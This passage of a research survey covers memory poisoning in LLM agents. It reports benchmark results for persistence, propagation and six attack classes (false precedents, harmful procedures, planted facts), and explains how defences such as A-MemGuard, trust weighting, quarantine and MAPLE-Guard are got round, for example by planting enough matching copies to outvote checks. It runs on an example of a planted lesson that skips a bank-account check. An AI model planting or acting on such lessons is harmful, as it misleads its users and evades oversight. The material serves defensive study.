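A planted text can reach a later task in two ways. In persistence, the agent retrieves an entry that contained the text from the start. In propagation, the agent writes the text into a new or previously clean entry and later retrieves that entry. Suppose the data-import agent applies lesson i to another supplier's file and stores a lesson from that successful import too. If the new lesson also leaves out the bank comparison, lesson i has propagated.

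Yang and colleagues classified every retrieval of the planted text in the basic test. Depending on the system, 60% to 82% of these retrievals returned only original entries, 1% to 8% returned only later copies, and 13% to 32% returned both. A-MEM had the most copying. If someone had removed only its original entries immediately before each retrieval, a copy would still have reached the agent in about 40% of cases.

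Retrieving both may also make the text more persuasive. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction can look like an established requirement. With the adapted texts, the agent retrieved copies more often, and in most systems it also more often acted on what it retrieved. The two changes occurred together, so the test doesn't show that the copies caused the extra compliance.

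### A store that already holds ordinary history

Most of these tests began with an empty store, which favours the attacker. Yang and colleagues therefore ran 31 sequences in which the agent first took in a record of harmless conversations, averaging 48 sessions and about 500 messages. These sequences mixed all four kinds of work, so it is fairest to compare their results with those from the same mixed sequences without the history.

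The history hardly changed how often the systems stored the text, but it made retrieval much rarer. In A-MEM and Memora, the share of later tasks in which the system retrieved the text fell by more than 30 percentage points. In Letta it fell from 56% to 8%, and the text no longer affected any later task. Across the five systems, the text affected between 0% and 5% of later tasks.

The likely reason is that planted and genuine lessons compete for places in the model's input. Even so, 45% of Memora's runs had at least one affected task, because a planted text has many chances to affect a task over a long sequence. Pruning redundant lessons could increase the risk, because it leaves fewer genuine ones to compete with a planted lesson that survives. MemoryDojo did not test this, but a trial of any deletion rule could include a few planted lessons and measure how often the agent retrieves them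 before and after the deletion.

### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues compared kinds of planted content rather than memory systems. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes. They ran it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "written" is the percentage of cases in which the content entered memory, and "used" is the percentage of written cases in which it changed a response in a later session.

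| Class | What the agent encounters | OpenClaw written | OpenClaw used | Hermes written | Hermes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
| Conditional command | An instruction that depends on the user's next reply | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| Compaction | A claim that seems important enough to keep in a summary | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
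| Plausible fact | False information that looks worth saving | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
| False precedent | An invented record of a past success | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
| Procedure | A task whose steps become a harmful skill | n/a | n/a | 58 | 62 |
| Average | | 34 | 17 | 67 | 65 |

Across both agents, the write rate averages 50.46% and the use rate averages 41.05%. The use rate counts only attacks that were successfully written. Multiplying the two rates within each class gives the chance that an attack succeeds at both stages, which averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

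Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each agent uses its memory. Hermes saves more, summarises sooner, and adds its saved memory to the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model decides to search it. The features that help Hermes on long projects therefore also help an attacker. The researchers tested only one model, so the exact rates may not carry over to others. In some kinds of task, they also gave the agent the hostile content as labelled text, whereas in normal use it would find that content through a tool.

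The last two classes matter most for lessons from repairs. A false precedent has the same form as a real success story, and a harmful procedure can come from a task that the agent completed. If the agent also revises its own procedures, a planted step can become harder to remove. According to Dash and colleagues, such an agent treats every step that ran without an error as validated, and later steps may depend on it.

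Dash and colleagues also tested four defences designed for prompt injection and concluded that these give incomplete coverage. The best, PromptArmor, detected 68% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as an explicit command, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, precedents or procedures. DataFilter detected 23% of the attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting the defences for memory poisoning helped two somewhat and made PromptArmor slightly worse. The researchers explain that these tools look for hostile patterns in the incoming text, which a false but plausible fact doesn't contain.

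### Why maintenance rules miss planted lessons

The earlier sections describe rules for judging a lesson by its results, how often the agent uses it, or how it compares with other lessons. An attacker can plant a lesson that passes all of these tests.

A rule that admits only successful repairs would admit lesson i, because the repair worked and every loaded row matched the file. An attacker can also make up a success. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) gave an agent a store of 110 records about data analysis. One hundred described sound practice, and ten presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as methods that had worked before. When the agent searched the store for records relevant to 12 ordinary requests, the planted records (9% of the store) accounted for 23 of the 48 results (47.9%).

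The test was small, with one agent, one model (GPT-4o) and requests written by hand. It measured what the agent retrieved, not how often it would have followed the bad advice. This attack route also required an agent that runs code it finds in documents. But the result shows that a few records can have influence far out of proportion to their number when they are labeled as past successes and closely match common requests.

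Checking each lesson more strictly helps against obviously unsafe advice. In *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a model that checked content for harm and errors cut the success rate of a MemoryGraft attack to about 5%, but an attack built on correct solutions with a very narrow scope still succeeded about 40% of the time.

Usefulness scores don't catch a planted lesson that helps most of the time. Suppose the agent uses lesson i on 200 files and one of them contains the thief's bank account. If someone traces the loss and records a failure, the lesson's Memory Worth is still 199/200, or 0.995. If nobody does, the score is 1, because the fraudulent invoice loaded correctly. Leave-one-out replay would find the harm only if the test files included an invoice with a changed account and the verifier checked for the change. Lin and colleagues warn that rules based on frequent or recent use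 may also keep hostile entries and discard legitimate ones.

An attacker may be able to influence the store without writing to it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* notes that someone who corrupts the performance signal gains indirect control over what the agent keeps. For example, if a supplier gave low ratings whenever the agent compared bank accounts, the agent could delete the lesson that requires the comparison.

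Methods for removing redundancy can keep a planted lesson in memory. If no other lesson removes the malformed total row, footprint deletion keeps lesson i, as it keeps lesson g, and SkillOps would miss a reworded copy. When merging copies, the agent should add up the evidence for lessons e and f. If it did the same for two versions of lesson i, it would count one attacker as two confirmations, because both versions came from the altered page. Lin and colleagues point out that a general lesson may rank higher in retrieval than the entry it came from, so consolidation can also give the planted content more authority.

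Neighbour votes work best against a single planted lesson that contradicts the rest of the store. A-MemGuard, a defence built for agents, similarly compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and treats disagreement as a warning. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that this works against attacks that plant few records, such as MemoryGraft, but fails when the attacker adds enough consistent ones to form the majority. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini, attacks on an agent protected by A-MemGuard succeeded 36.0% of the time with three reworded copies of the hostile text and 68.1% of the time with five. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) identifies the underlying mistake as assuming that a forged entry will look unusual.

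Some attacks don't require a false record. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways to interfere with how an agent forms its memory. Two involve false content, either in the finished memory or in the evidence for it. The other three use genuine, successful experiences and change the range of situations they come from, which ones the agent keeps, or the order in which it consolidates them. The tests counted only questions that the model answered correctly both without memory and with a clean memory, which excluded errors it would have made anyway.

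All six models were vulnerable to all five kinds of interference. On multiple-choice questions, the average success rate ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The experiment on selection is the most relevant to deletion rules. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 96% of the questions correctly with the full set of true experiences, but only 29% with a misleading subset of them. An attacker who can influence what the agent deletes can therefore do as much damage as one who adds something false.

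Pan and colleagues also tried several defences on the same DeepSeek model. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Interference | No defence | Model as judge | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content | 31.7 | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| False evidence | 66.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| Misleading scope | 70.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Misleading selection | 68.9 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
| Misleading order | 56.8 | 53.6 | 21.4 |

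The judge made almost no difference, and A-MemGuard helped substantially only against a misleading order. The researchers controlled the agent's experiences directly, so these rates measure how vulnerable a model is once someone has tampered with its experiences, not how often an outsider could do so. Still, the results agree with the weaknesses of the other rules. A lesson can be true, successful and consistent with everything else in the store, and still have been planted by an attacker. For lesson i, the best warning sign is its source, a web page that someone outside the company could change, and none of these maintenance rules considers the source.

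## Provenance: tracing, distrusting and withdrawing a lesson

The data-import agent can judge lesson i by its source only if it recorded that source when it stored the lesson. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, define an item's provenance as the source, time and processing steps that produced it. For a lesson from a repair, a useful record has four parts:

- Source: the task, plus any web pages, files, messages or people that supplied part of the repair.
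- Approval: who or what accepted the repair, and what they checked.
- Evidence: the original file, the error message and the test result, or links to them.
- Derivation: which earlier lessons the agent used to write this one, and which later lessons it wrote from it.

For lesson i, the record would list the supplier's help page as the source and a loading test as the only approval. A reader could see that the agent had switched off a payment check because of a page from outside the company, and that nobody in accounts had agreed to this.

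Some agents already keep parts of such a record. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that teaches itself to use a traffic simulator. Its knowledge pages list their sources, and its episodes list the stored items the agent used and every failed attempt. MemGuard, which stores the verifier's scores with each lesson, also records how often the agent has used the lesson and which other lessons conflict with it (Wang and colleagues).

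### Why deleting lesson a is not enough

Suppose the company replaces its database. The old one expected the month first, so lesson a's code turned 03/04/2026 into 04/03/2026. The new one expects the day first and reads the rearranged date as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agent deletes lesson a, but it had already copied the same code into lessons b and c and written a summary from all three. When the next invoice arrives, the agent retrieves b and loads the wrong date.

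*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in an agent that wrote skills from command-line tasks over five rounds. The agent could see its existing skills whenever it wrote new ones. Its success rate peaked in the third round, and by the fifth it was only two points above the first. Deleting the skills that had caused the decline recovered 17% of the loss. According to Lin and colleagues, also deleting everything derived from those skills recovered more, but not all of it.

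Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, partly because existing skill libraries don't record which skills the model could see when it wrote a new one. An agent that does record this can at least find the later skills that a bad one may have influenced.

### MemoRepair

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe a procedure for withdrawing a lesson together with everything built from it. It uses a graph with an arrow from each stored item to every item that the agent produced from it. Suppose someone supplies a corrected version of lesson a. MemoRepair then takes these steps:

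1. It follows the arrows from the old lesson a and takes a, b, c and the summary out of use before repairing anything.
2. It chooses a repair method for each derived item. It can rerun a calculation, have a model rewrite a text, or retrain a skill that consists of model weights. An item stays withdrawn if too little valid material remains to rebuild it.
3. It selects the repairs that are worth their cost.
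4. It carries them out in order, so b and c come before the summary that needs them.
5. It tests each replacement and returns it to use only if it passes and everything it depends on has passed too.

Withdrawing everything first leaves the agent without those lessons during the repair. In the experiments, skipping that step cut the repair time by about half, but every outdated item stayed in use in the meantime.

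The third step is an optimisation problem. Let w be the value of repairing an item, c its cost, and λ the weight given to cost. With x equal to 1 for each item selected and 0 for the rest, MemoRepair maximises

Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ

It may select only items it can repair, and it must also select everything those repairs require.

Suppose the net values, w − λc, are −2 for b, −1 for c and +6 for the summary. Neither b nor c is worth repairing alone, but the summary needs both, and the three together have a net value of +3, so MemoRepair repairs them all. If c can't be rebuilt because the branch office's original file is gone, the summary can't be rebuilt either. That leaves only b, at −2, so all three stay withdrawn.

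Checking every combination would take too long in a large store, but a method called minimum cut finds the exact answer quickly. It treats the items as junctions in a network of pipes. A pipe runs from the source to each item with a positive net value, and another runs from each item with a negative net value to the drain. Each pipe's capacity is the size of that value. Uncuttable pipes run from each item to the items it requires. The method finds the cut with the smallest total capacity that stops the flow. In the example, the pipes from b and c have a total capacity of 3 and the summary's pipe has a capacity of 6, so the method cuts the pipes from b and c, which means accepting the losses on those two items and repairing everything.

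Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records from ToolBench, where agents call software tools, and MemoryArena, where they work through long series of related tasks. For items with an available repair method, the table shows the percentage that returned to use and the cost relative to attempting every possible repair.

| Benchmark and change | All repairs attempted (%) | MemoRepair (%) | MemoRepair's cost |
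|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, source deleted | 24.6 | 22.4 | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, source corrected | 48.8 | 45.1 | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool changed | 38.7 | 36.5 | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, source deleted | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, source corrected | 35.6 | 33.1 | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool changed | 18.4 | 17.0 | 0.64 |

The selection method keeps more than 90% of the achievable repairs while using 57% to 76% of the resources. But most withdrawn items are never restored, even when the system attempts every repair. In MemoryArena, many items can't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

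Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items in use, while MemoRepair left none. This result follows from MemoRepair's design, and deleting everything downstream achieves it too. The study's task score is a formula that deducts points for missing and outdated items, so the experiments don't show that agents complete more tasks after a repair.

The zero also requires a complete set of links, because a single missing link hides everything beyond it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% raised that to 61.8%.

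If a system records too many links, deleting one source can erase too many memories. Lin and colleagues' system, LinEra, counts everything in the model's context as a source of what it wrote. When the model summarised whole conversation sessions, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73% of the derived memories. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%. The data-import agent should therefore write each lesson from as few sources as possible and record all of them.

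### Trust levels by source

Withdrawal helps only after someone has identified a bad lesson. An agent can use provenance earlier by giving less weight to lessons from sources it has no reason to trust.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests Aegis, a memory system that labels each item by the channel it came through. The user's messages count as trusted, while web pages, tool results and text from other agents count as untrusted. Retrieval ranks items by a weighted sum of similarity and trust. The attack used plain false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, which made up 1.2% of the store and cut answer accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that screened the text of new items rejected none of the 360 false statements.

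With the default weights, a trusted item could outrank an untrusted one that was more similar to the question, but only if the gap was at most 0.175. The attacker had worded the false statements like the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, so the trust labels made no detectable difference.

A larger weight on trust worked against the attack, but it lowered every untrusted item's score by 0.245, while similarity could add at most 0.45. In a store where most untrusted items were harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. In another store, the evidence needed to answer the questions had come through untrusted channels. The ranking excluded all of that evidence for each of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

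The data-import agent would face the same problem, because some of its useful information comes from outside the company. The altered help page contained correct instructions for removing the total row, and a supplier's description of its own file format is often the best evidence about an ambiguous date. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much material from untrusted sources can be retrieved, instead of lowering that material's score, but has not built this.

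An attacker can also bypass the labels. If the agent summarises the help page and stores the summary as its own work, untrusted advice becomes trusted. Each derived lesson should therefore inherit the lowest trust level among its sources until someone with the authority to do so approves it.

### Quarantine before promotion

Another option is to store a new lesson but keep the agent from using it until it has passed further tests. Shang and colleagues built such a system, VaG, with three tiers called Cold, Warm and Hot. The agent can read only the Hot tier. A new skill starts in Cold and moves to Warm if it has the right format, does not lower the success rate on 14 separate tasks, and passes a model's check for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. It then moves to Hot if adding it to the skills already chosen raises the measured success rate.

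With VaG, the agent improved in every round and reached 72%, ten points above its best round without quarantine. Its store was also about a fifth of the size. While the store was still small, the agent did slightly worse with VaG than without it, because the tests also held back good skills.

Fourteen tasks are too few to assess rare lessons. Lesson d would stay in the Warm tier unless one of the tasks involved a repeated header. Lesson i could reach the Hot tier, because the tasks would probably not include an invoice with a changed bank account.

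### A-MemGuard

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes A-MemGuard, which produces a separate line of reasoning from each retrieved memory and measures how far each line departs from the others. It filters out the outliers and stores a lesson about each one to guide later decisions. If the agent retrieves lesson i along with several lessons to compare bank accounts, lesson i will stand out.

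*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95% of attacks and slows the system by about 15%. These secondhand figures need caution because the survey says A-MemGuard checks memories before they are stored, while other papers say it checks them at retrieval. If attackers plant enough matching entries, those entries can also become the majority, as the tests with reworded copies showed.

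A-MemGuard has nothing to compare when only one memory is relevant. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) argues that the method does not suit stores of facts at all, because a fact such as a colleague's email address does not come with a line of reasoning. A-MemGuard helped little in tests by Pan and colleagues, but their adapted version skipped the check when there was only one record, which may explain some of the weak results.

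A high rate of stopped attacks also doesn't show how many correct memories the method discards. It might discard lesson d, as a neighbour vote might.

### MAPLE-Guard

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit how far a planted lesson can spread among agents that share a store. It checks a lesson at four points: when an agent writes it, when the agent retrieves it, when it moves from a private store to a shared one, and when another agent reuses it. Fixed rules give each lesson a risk score between 0 and 1. Source and history make up 44% of the score, and most of the rest comes from suspicious phrases and patterns. Lessons also lose trust after failed tasks and gain it after successful ones.

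Suppose lesson i has an outside source but contains none of the suspicious phrases. Its source adds at most 0.24 to its score, and the retrieval check blocks a lesson on its total score only at 0.48 or above. So the data-import agent could probably still use lesson i, but could not share it, because MAPLE-Guard keeps every lesson marked as external out of the shared store. The same rule would stop the agent from sharing a correct lesson from the same page.

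In the main experiments, three of eight agents were attackers. The table shows results from a version of AppWorld in which agents chose which action to take. A damaged output is a wrong answer from an honest agent that had retrieved a planted memory.

| Version | Tasks solved (%) | Damaged outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 88.4 | 0.1 |
| Retrieval check only | 65.0 | 21.6 |
| All four checks, no feedback from correct answers | 67.7 | 16.3 |

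Checking lessons before they spread clearly helped, but most of the benefit disappeared without feedback from known answers, which a working agent seldom has. The benefit was also much smaller in larger groups. With 50 agents, MAPLE-Guard reduced damaged outputs only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

The system lost little useful memory. Without an attack, the success rate fell by about 1.5 points in three of ten comparisons and rose in the other seven. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that forged provenance records could defeat the system, as could an attack that stays below the threshold at every step.

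### AM-Sentry

Torres and colleagues studied office assistants that read email from outsiders. Their defence, AM-Sentry, combines a policy for what to store with a screen for what the agent retrieves. The policy has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model rates each candidate's usefulness, reliability, type and origin. A formula then calculates its vulnerability score:

V = type × (1 − origin)

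The type rating is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0.1 for contact details. The origin rating is 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. AM-Sentry rejects anything with a V of 0.6 or more, so it rejects an instruction from an untrusted email, which scores 0.8. A workflow from the same email scores 0.56, and AM-Sentry accepts it if it seems useful enough, so lesson i could pass. A false email address can never score above 0.1, so this threshold never blocks it, although Torres and colleagues use that attack to illustrate the danger.

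The strictest level suits such cases better because it directly checks whether an item could change the agent's behaviour. It scores seven points in all, and a second model checks whether the candidate text has manipulated the first. This level admitted an average of 15% of the planted memories with three of the four models tested, but 77% with the fourth, a small Llama model.

Without a defence, about 60% of the planted memories changed what the agent did. Adding the retrieval screen reduced the end-to-end attack success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and 20% for Llama. The attackers did not know about AM-Sentry, so these figures may be too optimistic.

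The defence only slightly reduced the performance of A-MEM, an agent that mainly stores facts. Its answers to questions about a simulated working week were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the reference answers, and the score fell by 0.01 to 0.04. But ExpeL, the only agent in the test that stored past action plans, seemed to do worse as the policy became stricter.

The screen discards memories that contain instructions unless their source is trusted, on the principle that memories are information, not commands. But most lessons from repairs are instructions, such as "read the day first." A store of repairs would have to exempt instructions that the agent derived from its own verified work, and an attacker who can get a harmful repair past the test would benefit from the same exemption.

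### Versions, logs and human review

Some bad lessons will get past every defence, so the agent also needs a way to undo them. The simplest is to save a copy of the whole store at regular intervals. Restoring an old copy works even if nobody recorded which lessons came from which, but it also removes every good lesson learned since. If the provenance links are complete, the agent can withdraw only the bad lesson and those derived from it, so it makes sense to keep provenance records as well as copies.

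A restored copy can also bring back something the owner has since deleted. Lin and colleagues therefore require a rollback to apply all later deletions and permission changes to the old version. If the data-import agent restores last month's store, lesson i must stay deleted.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that does not overwrite its records in normal operation. It rebuilds its current memory by replaying its logs in order, and it regularly saves the logs in git, a program that keeps every earlier version of a file. An operator can trace any stored fact back to when the agent created it.

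In 19 days with one user, the agent made 24,035 detailed log entries, or about 1,265 a day. At ten seconds each, a day's entries would take three and a half hours to read. The agent also wrote 494 short accounts of its work, about 26 a day, which a person could easily read. But a language model writes those accounts, so the reviewer still has to check important claims against the detailed log.

Reviewing only the lessons is also a lot of work. SimSkill produced 150 skills and 153 knowledge pages in five days, or about 60 items a day. At five minutes each, a day's items would take five hours to review. A person should therefore concentrate on lessons that came from outside, changed a safeguard or led to many others.

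Such a reviewer could catch lesson g, and also lesson i by noticing who had recommended skipping the bank comparison. They would have more trouble with a plausible false number, which they would have to know or look up to correct. They would probably also miss the drift in SE-Agent, because each of its lessons about fixing bugs looked harmless on its own. A misleading selection of true experiences would probably get past them too, because they can't read the experiences that were removed. There seems to be little evidence on how many bad lessons people catch in practice, so an owner could plant a few harmless test errors and count how many the reviewer finds.

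Rolling back the memory or repairing a lesson can't undo what the agent has done outside its memory. Deleting lesson i won't return the money the company paid to the thief. But if the log records every file for which the agent retrieved the lesson or one of its descendants, the accounts department knows which other payments to check.
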